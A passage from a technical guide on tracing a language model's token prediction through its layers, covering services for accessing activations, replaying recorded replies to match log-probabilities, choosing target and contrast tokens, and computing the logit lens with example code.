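NDIF is free, but its pages differ on who may use it. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, users register for a key and all the hosted models are open for public use. NDIF's FAQ limits the publicly funded computers to people in research and education who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for lmprobe, a separate library for training probes, describes access as US-only. Someone outside the US can try to register but may need a US collaborator. The NNsight software is available worldwide for use on one's own hardware.

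NDIF's hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and a status page lists what is currently available. These models are well behind the strongest open-weight models of 2026. A researcher who notices something odd in a recent Kimi or GLM model may find that NDIF doesn't host that model and that Llama doesn't show the same behaviour.

NDIF also offers Workbench, a web application for running experiments on its models without writing code. Like PatchLens, it suits a first look at a prompt, but users of such applications can run only the analyses that the designers included.

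### What the European pilot found

In May and June 2025, a group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany ran its own copy of the NDIF software for European researchers. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes this pilot and is the best available account of how this kind of service works for people who did not build it. The group chose 16 researchers in seven countries from 29 applicants. The server had eight GPUs with 48 GB of memory each and ran models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

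Requests rose to more than 700 a day near the end, and the server completed the majority of them. The features participants used most included activation patching and the logit lens. Participants rated onboarding and ease of use 4.2 out of 5 on average. About half estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, another third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person estimated more than 50 per cent.

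Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. The reported split of a half, a third and one person adds up exactly if six people answered, and their other percentages would also fit six. The ratings are encouraging, but they may come from a minority of the 16 participants, and people who gave up on the service were probably less likely to reply.

Some downloads of activations took up to 30 minutes, and users asked for compressed results and for a logit lens that runs on the server. Models sometimes froze, and some that were spread over several GPUs crashed. Users had no automatic way to retry after a lost connection. The software could not put two models on one GPU, so GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) occupied a whole 48 GB card, while the 70-billion-parameter model needed five cards. An investigator using a service like this should save small results and send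 short requests, so that an interruption loses little work.

The university planned to keep the server running for selected pilot users after the project. Researchers in Europe who lack a US collaborator may therefore be able to use it, but access is uncertain.

### Running an open-weight model oneself

Researchers can also run the model on their own machine or a rented server instead of using a shared service. At 16 bits, a model of 70 billion parameters needs about 141 GB for its weights. Two 80 GB GPUs leave 19 GB for everything else, which is enough for short texts. Downloading the weights at 60 MB per second takes 39 minutes. Compressing the weights to fewer bits reduces the memory needed and the download time, but changes the model's probabilities slightly.

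NNsight works the same way on such a machine as on NDIF. However, the names of a model's parts differ between model families. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a library built on NNsight that gives the parts the same names in more than 50 models from 16 families and includes a logit lens. TransformerLens also offers uniform names, but it reimplements each model to do so, which can introduce small numerical differences from the original.

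Dumas gives an example of what can go wrong without such a layer. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, which most of these tools use to run models, the layers of Llama and Qwen began to return a plain array of numbers instead of a tuple with the array as its first item. Existing code that took "item 0" of the output still ran without an error, but it now got only the array for the first text in the batch. If the next instruction was meant to select the last token position, it instead selected the last number in every token's vector. Many experiments therefore gave wrong results.

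When nnterp loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the expected shape and that changing an activation changes the output. These checks caught this problem on the first day, though Dumas describes them as sanity tests, not a guarantee. In late 2025 he was still working out how to support remote execution on NDIF, so nnterp is mainly for local work. Its documentation also advises users to learn NNsight first, because anything complex still requires it.

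Speed matters when an investigation covers thousands of replies. NNsight and nnterp normally run models through Hugging Face's library, which generates text slowly. vLLM-Lens is a plugin for vLLM, a widely used serving engine, and can return or change the residual stream while vLLM generates text. Its developers timed several tools as they generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B and extracted one layer's activations at every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than plain Hugging Face code, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20 per cent slower than vLLM without any extraction.

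The developers note that they ran the tests on the computing cluster for which they had tuned their own tool, and that they did not test nnsight's remote execution. In their provisional test of a later development version, nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. The factor of 10.6 therefore applies to an old version of nnsight, which has since reached version 0.8.4. Blum and colleagues also found nnsight and TransformerLens too slow for a production service. They report that OrigaMI, their modification of vLLM, adds as little as a hundredth of the delay that existing frameworks add.

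These factors hardly matter for tracing one token in one reply, because that takes only a single pass through the model. A better reason to choose vLLM-Lens is the size of model it can handle. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 dialogues with the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, using four machines with four H100 GPUs each. vLLM-Lens reads only the residual stream. A logit lens needs no other activations, but the user has to apply the normalisation and W_U separately, preferably on the same server.

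Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, can be used without writing code or supplying hardware, and it also has an API. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong, 2026) provides a tool there that describes an activation in words. A visitor chats with a model, selects a token and reads the description. The tool covers only one layer of each model, layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so it cannot follow a prediction from layer to layer. According to the page, the descriptions can also be wrong, so an investigator can use them to form a guess about what an activation represents but has to test that guess elsewhere.

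### Confidential prompts and the risk to the host

The host of a remote experiment receives the prompt and the user's code, and produces the results on its own machines. NDIF also tracks each person's use of the service. Heithoff and colleagues listed alignment with European data-protection law among their plans, so users of the pilot could not assume that this work was complete. Before sending anything confidential, an investigator should find out who can read the requests and how long the host keeps them. Saved activations need the same care as the text, since anyone who has them can often reconstruct much of it.

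If the prompt contains medical records or a client's documents, the safest choice is to run the model on one's own hardware. A rented server is the next best, though its owner still has physical control of it. Sometimes the investigator can replace the names and figures in the prompt with invented ones. The investigator then needs to check that the model still shows the behavior under investigation, since changing the input may change it.

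The host also takes a risk, because it runs strangers' code. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code inside a model, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. That is affordable inside a company but not for a free public service. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and gives users no direct access to the weights. Users can simulate the effect of different weights by changing the activations, which doesn't affect anyone else's experiment.

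Users might also try to copy the model. This doesn't matter for Llama, which anyone can download, but it is one reason companies with closed models would hesitate to offer such access. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes that hosts limit how much data users can take out, so that stealing a large model would require months or years of all users' combined downloads. The proposal depends on honest users needing very little data. They can work within a strict limit if the server computes the lens and returns only top-ten readouts. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the full lens logits of about 3,400 tokens take up as much space as the weights, whereas top-ten readouts would reach that size only after 22 million tokens.

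Bau hopes companies will eventually give outside researchers this kind of access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible and encourage commercial providers to adopt it, but the large providers do not yet offer it through their public interfaces.

### Choosing a route

| Situation | Route | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The reply came from a closed model | Look for the same behaviour in an open-weight model | The two models may compute it differently |
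| No programming; the model is on NDIF | Workbench | Only the analyses it includes |
| A few prompts, some Python; the model is on NDIF | NNsight with remote execution | US affiliation or collaborator; possible waiting; the host receives the prompt |
| In Europe without a US collaborator | Ask about eDIF, or rent a server and use NNsight | eDIF is for selected pilot users; a server costs money |
| A small model, or a comparison of several families | nnterp on one's own machine | Limited by local memory |
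| A description in words of one activation | Neuronpedia | Few models, one layer of each; descriptions may be wrong |
| Thousands of replies, or a very large open-weight model | vLLM-Lens on a rented server | Residual stream only; needs several large GPUs |
| A confidential prompt | NNsight, nnterp or vLLM-Lens on hardware one controls | Cost and set-up time |

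## Reproducing the observation and defining what to measure

After choosing a token and getting access to activations, an investigator has to connect two runs of the model. The first produced the reply and its log-probabilities. The second, on a machine that returns activations, can explain the first only if it gives the same probabilities. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message. If the start token is missing or the chat format is wrong, the model still produces plausible readouts, but they are for a different prediction from the one the investigator observed.

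### The hand-off record

The prompt, the reply and the log-probabilities are enough to find the chosen position in the text again, but repeating the computation takes a fuller record. That record is best made at the time of the first observation, because some of it can't be reconstructed later.

| Item | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version; for an open-weight model, also the revision of the files and the bits per weight | A name such as "Llama 3.1 70B" covers base, instruction-tuned and compressed versions |
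| Token identifiers of prompt and reply | The same text can split into tokens in more than one way |
| System prompt and chat template | Both put text in front of the user's message |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | They affect which token the model drew, and may affect the reported log-probabilities |
| Provider, serving software if known, date and time | One model name can stand for different computations at different hosts and times |
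| Log-probabilities of the chosen token and its listed alternatives | The second run has to match them |

A token identifier is the token's number in the vocabulary. Many hosts return tokens only as strings, so the investigator has to look up the numbers in the model's tokeniser. Strings alone can mislead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports one host whose output tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokeniser.

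The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The host may add its own instructions, and the system prompt can change without notice. In three incidents in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on X.

### Replaying the text

Sending the prompt again does not reliably repeat an observation, because at a temperature above zero the model samples a new reply. Token 26 then follows different text, and its distribution is conditioned on that text rather than the original.

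Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The researchers had Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, write 1,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

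Replay avoids the problem by leaving out the sampling. The investigator joins the recorded prompt and reply into one sequence of token identifiers and runs the model over it once. Every position then has exactly the text before it that it had in the original run, and the model returns its distribution there, whichever token it would now prefer. With an open-weight model in PyTorch, replay takes a few lines:

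```python
ids = prompt_ids + reply_ids
logits = model(torch.tensor([ids])).logits[0]
logprobs = logits.float().log_softmax(-1)
row = len(prompt_ids) + 26 - 2
print(logprobs[row, candidate_ids])
```

`prompt_ids` contains everything before the reply, including the system prompt and the template's markers. The same sequence can go into an NNsight trace, which also gives access to the layers.

### Reading token 26 at position 25

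The −2 in the code includes 1 for the usual shift by one position, which puts the distribution for the reply's token 26 at token 25, and 1 because Python counts rows from 0.

If the prompt has 40 tokens, the reply's 26th token is the 66th in the sequence. The model computes that token's distribution from the state at the 65th token, which is row 64 in Python. The distribution for the reply's first token comes from the state at the last prompt token, usually a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

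Published formulas can add to the confusion. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, draw on three years of maintaining a widely used library for testing models. They write the log-probability of an answer y after a prompt of n tokens as

log P(y | x) = Σ_i l(n + i, y_i), with i running from 0

In their notation, row n + i holds the prediction *of* token n + i, which a Python array stores in row n + i − 1. Anyone who copies the formula directly into code will read every prediction one position too late.

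An investigator can easily catch this error by computing the average log-probability of the whole reply three times, reading from one row early, the supposed row, and one row late. A model usually gives its own reply a far higher probability at the correct rows than at their neighbours, so the highest average identifies the offset.

### Spaces, start tokens and templates

Most current tokenisers join a word in the middle of a sentence to the space before it, so " Rome" and "Rome" are different tokens. After "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts " Rome", with the space. If the prompt ends in a space, that space becomes a separate token. The prediction then moves one position later, and the model has to produce "Rome" after a separate space, a sequence that was rare in its training data. An investigator who looks up " Rome" may find that its probability has dropped sharply,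 although the model's knowledge of the Colosseum has not changed.

Biderman and colleagues' library moves any space at the end of a prompt to the beginning of the answer. They also warn that tokenizing a prompt and an answer separately can produce different tokens than tokenizing the whole text. Using the recorded token identifiers in a replay avoids this ambiguity.

Many models expect a special token at the very start of the input. Some software adds it automatically and some doesn't, and a template may add a second one. Leaving out the special token makes the input unlike the training data and moves every later token one position earlier. In the example above, the prompt would shrink from 40 tokens to 39. Row 64 would then hold the state at token 26, so a script that hard-codes row 64 would report the prediction for token 27 rather than token 26.

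A chat template combines a list of messages into one sequence by adding fixed text and special markers. A replay with the wrong template, or with none, gives the model different text to continue. Some templates insert the current date, so the same messages can produce different tokens on different days. Comparing the token identifiers at the start of the original and replayed sequences reveals most of these differences, and printing the tokens as text shows what they are.

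Biderman and colleagues illustrate how much format can matter, although they compared question formats, not chat templates. They tested the open-weight model GPT-NeoX-20B on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. It got 72.4 per cent right when they scored the probability of each answer's text. When they listed the options and scored the letters A to D, it got 26.5 per cent, about the rate of guessing, so a researcher who had used only the letters would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing.

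### Why correct replays still differ

Even with identical tokens, the second run will seldom give exactly the same log-probabilities. One cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a neural network with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they are added affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while starting with the last two gives 0.1.

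Thinking Machines Lab argues that the variation between runs comes mainly from changes in batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. The software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's log-probabilities depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers instead blame parallel processing, in which partial results arrive in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

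They then replaced the operations responsible with versions that always add in the same order. All 1,000 Feynman replies came out identical, which is strong evidence for their explanation. The replacements were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds by default and 42 seconds with their improved version. The serving engine SGLang has a deterministic mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Such a mode is available to anyone running their own server, but to few users of hosted models.

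At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. The two candidates in the Feynman example must therefore have had almost equal probabilities for rounding to reverse their order, and the split of 992 to 8 does not mean that "Queens" had a probability of 99.2 per cent. Repeated runs diverge most easily at positions with such small margins, which are also the positions an investigator is most likely to choose.

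Replaying a reply can itself change the log-probabilities, even on the same server with the same weights. The original run produced the reply one token at a time and cached its earlier results, whereas a replay processes the whole text together, so the attention sums may run in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab compared log-probabilities from a serving engine with those from training software for the same model. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. For small differences, KL divergence is about half the mean squared difference in log-probability, so 0.001 corresponds to differences of roughly 0.045. This gives a first idea of how large a mismatch may be when the model is the same.

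Another cause is quantisation, the compression of weights to fewer bits, which hosts of open-weight models often use and do not always disclose. Differences in serving software are also a cause. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several hosts of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and ran the same models locally, always taking the most probable token. The hosts' replies never matched the local ones exactly.

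A host may also replace or update a model without telling users. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a model served by one provider, and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times a year, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of a change within three months. The rate varied by provider, from 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

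These counts have no independent confirmation. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two would not give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The threshold was strict, so smaller changes probably went uncounted.

### Setting the tolerance

The acceptance check compares the log-probabilities from the replay with those in the record, for the same candidates at the same position. How close they need to be depends on how much the original host's log-probabilities vary between identical requests.

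To measure this variation, the investigator sends the same request 10 or 20 times, preferably spread over a day or more so that the server's load varies. If the host lets users supply the beginning of a reply, the request can contain the first 25 recorded tokens and ask for one more. Otherwise, only the repeats that reproduce those 25 tokens are usable. If too few do, the variation at the first token of the reply is a rough substitute.

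Chauvin and colleagues' measure of distance also suits this purpose:

S = (1/K) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i is candidate i's average log-probability in one set of requests, b_i is its average in the other, and K is the number of candidates that appear on any list. A candidate missing from a list gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

Suppose an open-weight model had returned the five candidates that Berry obtained from GPT-4o at position 26. The second column of the table gives their log-probabilities, and the other two columns show invented replays.

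| Candidate | Recorded | Correct replay | Wrong template |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | −0.71 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| full stop | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.52 |
| "as" | −2.50 | −2.47 | −2.90 |
| comma | −3.05 | −3.09 | −3.40 |
| "during" | −5.63 | −5.72 | −5.20 |
| Distance S from the record | | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| "and" minus full stop | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.78 |

If single identical requests to the original host typically differ by 0.03 to 0.05, the first replay passes and the second fails. The last row matters as much as the distance, because the investigator wants to explain why "and" led the full stop by 0.28, and in the failed replay the full stop leads.

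Chauvin and colleagues also test for statistical significance. They pool ten lists from each side, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and count how often the distance between the new groups is at least as large as the original distance. This is the right test for whether anything at all has changed, but it is too strict for accepting a replay on other hardware. With enough requests, a constant difference of 0.02 will become significant even though it doesn't affect the investigation. A mismatch slightly above the host's own variation is acceptable if it is small compared with the gap to be explained. In the example, a mismatch of 0.04 is small compared with a gap of 0.28, but it would not be small compared with a gap of 0.05.

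A replay returns a distribution at every position, so the comparison can cover the whole reply. If the replay doesn't match the original, the pattern of differences often indicates the cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Recorded tokens improbable almost everywhere | Reading one position early or late |
| Large differences from the first token of the reply | Wrong template, system prompt, start token or model version |
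| Good agreement up to one position, then a break | Different tokens at that point |
| All gaps between candidates larger or smaller by the same factor | Log-probabilities reported after temperature |
| Small differences throughout | Rounding, serving software or mild quantisation |

### Testing whether the host serves the stated model

If every setting matches and the probabilities still differ, the host may be serving something other than the model it names. Asking the model to identify itself does not help. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family and developer, but correctly gave their size or quantisation less than 5 per cent of the time. Several models from other families were also misled by a system prompt saying they were Llama.

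The text of the replies is not much more useful for detecting quantisation. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its quantised version, and accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The same method reaches about 98 per cent when telling entirely different models apart. Benchmark scores also changed little in most cases. Quantising Llama-3-70B, for example, lowered its MMLU score from 78.2 to 77.8.

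Another method compares whole distributions of replies. Gao and colleagues' test collects many short replies from two sources and measures whether replies from different sources agree less, token by token, than replies from the same source. In Cai and colleagues' trials on smaller models, the test detected quantisation less than a fifth of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative for auditing hosts of open-weight models. One of its test cases is a host that answers a growing share of requests with a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9b-it.

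Log-probabilities carry more information per request. To measure how much, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by training them further, removing weights or adding random noise. They compared ten requests to the original with ten to each altered version. The results below give the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing), which is the chance that a method scores an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one.

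| Method | Area under the curve | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The log-probability method could detect a single step of further training, though it struggled with LoRA training, which makes much smaller changes to the weights. None of the altered versions was a quantised model. Rounding the weights has a similar effect to adding random noise to them, so the result probably applies to quantised models too, but the experiment does not establish this. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses the first output token of a single query, and its method is for users who know nothing about the model's parameters.

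To use this method, an investigator need only send "x" to the host ten times on the day of the first observation and save the lists. If a later set differs clearly, something at the host has changed, though the test cannot distinguish new weights from new software. The test also cannot rule out deliberate deception, because a dishonest host could recognise it and send it to the correct model. With a closed model, the investigator has no reference copy, so the test can show only that the service has changed since an earlier date.

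### Choosing a target and a foil

Once the replay matches, the observation has to become a number that the investigator can follow through the layers. The usual choice is the logit difference between a target and a foil:

logit difference = z_target − z_foil = (w_target − w_foil) · norm(h_L)

where w_target and w_foil are the two tokens' rows of W_U. The right-hand side shows why the measure is convenient. Subtracting one row from the other gives a single direction, and the logit difference measures how far the normalised state points along it.

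The target's probability alone is harder to interpret. Suppose "Queens" has a probability of 0.45 and "New" has 0.44. If another token becomes more likely, both might fall by a third, to 0.30 and 0.293. The probability of "Queens" has dropped by 15 percentage points, but the ratio between the two probabilities is the same, and so is their logit difference.

The foil determines which question the investigation answers. In the Feynman sentence, if we compare "Queens" with "New", we are asking why the model named the borough before the city. If we compare it with "Brooklyn", we are asking why the model chose Queens over another borough, which is closer to a question about a fact. A foil should be a candidate to which the model gave non-negligible probability, or one that would be correct if the prompt were slightly different.

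The target and foil should each be a single token in the model's vocabulary, with the same capitalisation and use of a leading space. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the choice of word with the choice of spelling. The investigator has to check this with each model's tokeniser. Even a suitable token can begin more than one answer, as "New" does in "New York City" and "New Jersey".

### Writing a contrast prompt

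A logit difference of 2 in favour of "Rome" over "Paris" may come from what the prompt mentions or from a general bias towards "Rome". To separate the two, the investigator measures the same difference on a contrast prompt, which changes only the detail that should decide the answer. Lincroft and colleagues pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the difference falls from 2 to −3, changing the landmark has shifted it by 5.

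The two prompts should preferably have the same number of tokens, with the changed words in the same places, because later experiments move activations between corresponding positions. "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so another four-token landmark is a better match than a two-token one. Each prompt also has to produce the behaviour being studied. In Lincroft and colleagues' workshop, one participant wanted to study rhyme with a "roses are red" verse but had to rewrite it because the model completed the first version with a more common word that didn't rhyme.

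*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) has a good example of a careful contrast. In its passages, one character puts an object in a box and another moves it to a basket. The only important difference between versions is whether the first character is there to see the move. Each passage ends with a phrase such as "John believes the book is in the", and the researchers subtract the log-probability of "basket" from that of "box". When both words are single tokens, the result equals the logit difference.

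A model might simply favour the first or last place mentioned, so the researchers varied both orders and the wording of the final sentence, which gave 16 versions of each of 12 stories. Across the 41 open-weight models they tested, seeing the move shifted the difference by 1.5 towards the basket, which multiplies the odds of "basket" over "box" by about 4.5.

Counting correct answers would miss part of this effect. A model's difference might be 2.5 when John has not seen the move and 1.0 when he has. The model would score "box" higher in both cases and get half the answers right, the same as guessing, even though its difference changes with what John saw.

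### Answers that take several tokens

When two answers begin with the same token, as "San Francisco" and "San Diego" do, the investigator includes "San" in the replay and compares "Francisco" with "Diego" at the next position. To examine why the model began with "San", the investigator can make a separate comparison one position earlier.

One can compare whole answers by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens, as Biderman and colleagues do. Trott and colleagues did the same when a location took more than one token.

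Summed log-probabilities tend to favour short answers, because every extra token adds a negative number. Suppose one answer is a single token with a log-probability of −1.2, and another has three tokens at −0.9, −0.3 and −0.3. The first has the higher total, −1.2 against −1.5, but the second has the higher average per token, −0.5 against −1.2. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the dependence on the tokeniser. A third correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. These choices can reverse the result, so an experiment's report should state which one it uses.

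A sum over an answer's tokens combines several positions, each with its own internal state, so the layer readouts at any one position can't fully explain it. The first token that differs between the answers is normally a better measure for studying the model's internals, and the sum can then be used to check that the whole answers rank the same way.

Rewriting the question so that the answer is a letter makes each answer a single token, but it also changes the task. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7 per cent on the harder part of ARC when Biderman and colleagues compared the text of the answers, and 81.3 per cent when they compared the letters. A finding about how a model chooses "B" may therefore not explain how it came to write "Queens" in ordinary prose.

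### When the observed model is closed

An investigator who replays a closed model's reply in an open-weight stand-in needs a different acceptance check, because the two models' log-probabilities will not match. Their tokenisers may also divide the text differently, so token 26 in one may be token 24 in the other. The investigator therefore has to locate the position by the characters before it and check that the target and foil are each a single token in the stand-in's vocabulary.

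The stand-in should then show the same behaviour, including the same response to contrast prompts. Agreement on one prompt is weak evidence, because many models could prefer the same word for different reasons. The evidence is stronger if both models shift in the same direction on twenty pairs of prompts.

Trott and colleagues' results show how uncertain it can be to choose a stand-in for a closed model. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found that one closed model, text-davinci-002, responded to what a character knew. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, so nobody outside the company can test it again. In the new study, 14 of the 41 open-weight models individually showed a statistically reliable effect. The others may have had effects too small to detect, but an investigator who picked one model at random would probably have had no clear effect to trace. Larger models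 generally did better, which favours a large stand-in, although providers seldom publish the size of a closed model.

A stand-in that behaves identically to the closed model may still compute the answer differently. The models in He, Wu and colleagues' experiment did so even though they differed only in random seed. The investigator's findings about the stand-in's internals are therefore only hypotheses about the closed model.

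The hypothesis may still lead to predictions that the investigator can test against the closed model's outputs. If the stand-in relies on the last place mentioned in a story, the investigator can reverse the order of the places and see whether the closed model's answer changes too. If the answer stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong for that model. A change would be consistent with the explanation, but a different mechanism could also have produced it.

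## Computing and reading the logit lens

A successful replay gives the investigator a logit difference at the output, but not the layer at which it arose. Finding that out means reading the same quantity after every layer. The usual method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post that a writer known as nostalgebraist published in August 2020. Nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final readout to the vectors from its earlier layers and found that the results often made sense. In the notation used so far, the logit lens is

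p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and norm and W_U are the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. One can think of p_ℓ as the prediction the model would make if all the layers after ℓ added nothing. The lens has no parameters of its own, so there is nothing to train.

Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why a readout meant for the last layer might work at earlier ones. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the meaning of a direction the same from layer to layer. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that early readouts will work, and in some models they are unreliable.

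### From a saved state to a reading

The investigator replays the recorded text and captures the state after each layer at the position just before the target token. Each state then goes through the final normalisation and W_U. The following function does this for one state and keeps the results worth saving:

```python
def read(state, target, foil):
    z = lm_head(norm(state)).float()
    best = z.log_softmax(-1).topk(10)
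    pair = z[[target, foil]]
    ranks = 1 + (z > pair[:, None]).sum(-1)
    return best, pair, ranks
```

`target` and `foil` are token identifiers. The function returns the ten most probable tokens with their log-probabilities, the logits of the target and foil, and their ranks in the vocabulary, where rank 1 is the most probable token. For a hosted model, these lines go inside the NNsight trace.

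A toy model with d = 2 and three tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Its W_U has the rows Rome (2, 0), Paris (0, 2) and "the" (1, 1), and it uses RMSNorm with a learned scale of 1. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 1) after an early layer, (1, 7) after a middle layer and (7, 1) after the last.

The middle state has a root mean square of √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so normalisation turns it into (0.2, 1.4). The logits are 0.4 for Rome, 2.8 for Paris and 1.6 for "the". Their exponentials are 1.49, 16.44 and 4.95, which add up to 22.89. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probabilities in the second row of the table.

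| Layer | State | Normalised state | Rome | Paris | "the" | Rome minus Paris (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Middle | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 6.5% | 72% | 22% | −2.4 |
| Last | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 72% | 6.5% | 22% | +2.4 |

The output alone shows that the model favoured Rome with a probability of 72 per cent. The lens also shows that Paris had an equally large lead at the middle layer, so the investigator can try to explain what changed between that layer and the last.

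### Checking the code

At the last layer, the lens and the model perform the same calculation, so the lens must reproduce the model's own logits. Comparing the two sets of logits takes one line of code and catches most mistakes. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this check on Qwen3.5-9B, in which the captured vectors that enter W_U reproduced the original logits up to 16-bit rounding.

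It catches mistakes such as leaving out the normalisation. In the toy example, multiplying the raw state (7, 1) by W_U gives logits of 14, 2 and 8, and a probability of 99.8 per cent for Rome instead of 72 per cent. The ranking of the tokens stays the same here because every number in the state has the same learned scale. In real models the scales differ, so the ranking can change too. Readers can easily pick up this mistake from the literature. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of interpretability methods, gives both a formula and pseudo-code for the logit lens that multiply the raw state by the output matrix.

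Normalising twice is harder to notice because the values stay in their usual range. Suppose the toy model's learned scale were (1, 3). One normalisation turns (7, 1) into (1.4, 0.6), and Rome leads Paris by 1.6 logits. A second normalisation turns that into (1.30, 1.67), and Paris leads by 0.74 logits.

This can happen when software has already applied part of the normalisation. Hugging Face's library can return the states from all layers, and for most models only the last one is already normalised. An investigator who finds that the last layer matches the model's output only without normalisation may then skip normalisation at every layer and misread the earlier ones. TransformerLens can merge the learned scale into W_U when it loads a model, so a lens that applies the full normalisation would multiply by the scale twice. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a software package for fitted lenses, therefore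 loads GPT-2 with merging switched off.

Published lenses also differ in which normalisation they apply. Nostalgebraist's plots use states after the layer norm but before its learned scale and offset, so code that follows the formula above may produce slightly different top tokens. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of how models count letters, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) read the stream just before each attention block and each MLP. They pass each state through the "corresponding" normalisation layer unless it has already been through one. If that means the layer of the attention block or MLP that comes next, their readings are not directly comparable with those of a lens that uses the final normalisation throughout.

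The last-layer check cannot catch a wrong capture point at earlier layers. The code might save an attention block's update instead of the whole stream, or each layer's input instead of its output, which shifts every reading by one layer. To catch these errors, the investigator also saves the attention and MLP updates for a few layers and confirms that adding them to the previous state gives the next one. The layer numbering also needs checking, since row 0 of a published plot may be the embedding or the output of the first layer. Dumas's nnterp has separate accessors for the input and output of each layer, attention block and MLP, which prevents some of this confusion.

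Some models have an extra step after W_U. Gemma models replace each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which keeps logits between −30 and 30. He, Shen and colleagues point out that this preserves the ranking but changes the probabilities. It also changes the differences between logits. For example, logits of 28 and 24 become 21.96 and 19.92, which reduces the gap from 4 to about 2. An investigator who omits this step will recover the model's top tokens at the last layer but not its log-probabilities.

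### Reading a heatmap

Applying the lens at every layer and position produces a grid of readings, usually drawn as a heatmap. In nostalgebraist's version, the columns are token positions, with the input tokens along the bottom and the tokens that actually come next along the top. The rows are layers, and each cell contains the most probable token at that layer and position. The cell's colour shows that token's logit, and an outline marks the cells that match the model's final prediction.

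He, Shen and colleagues print complete grids of this kind. The table shows part of one, for Ministral-3-8B with the input "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Paris".

| Layer | "in" | "the" | "city" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | outside | erz | van | Alles |
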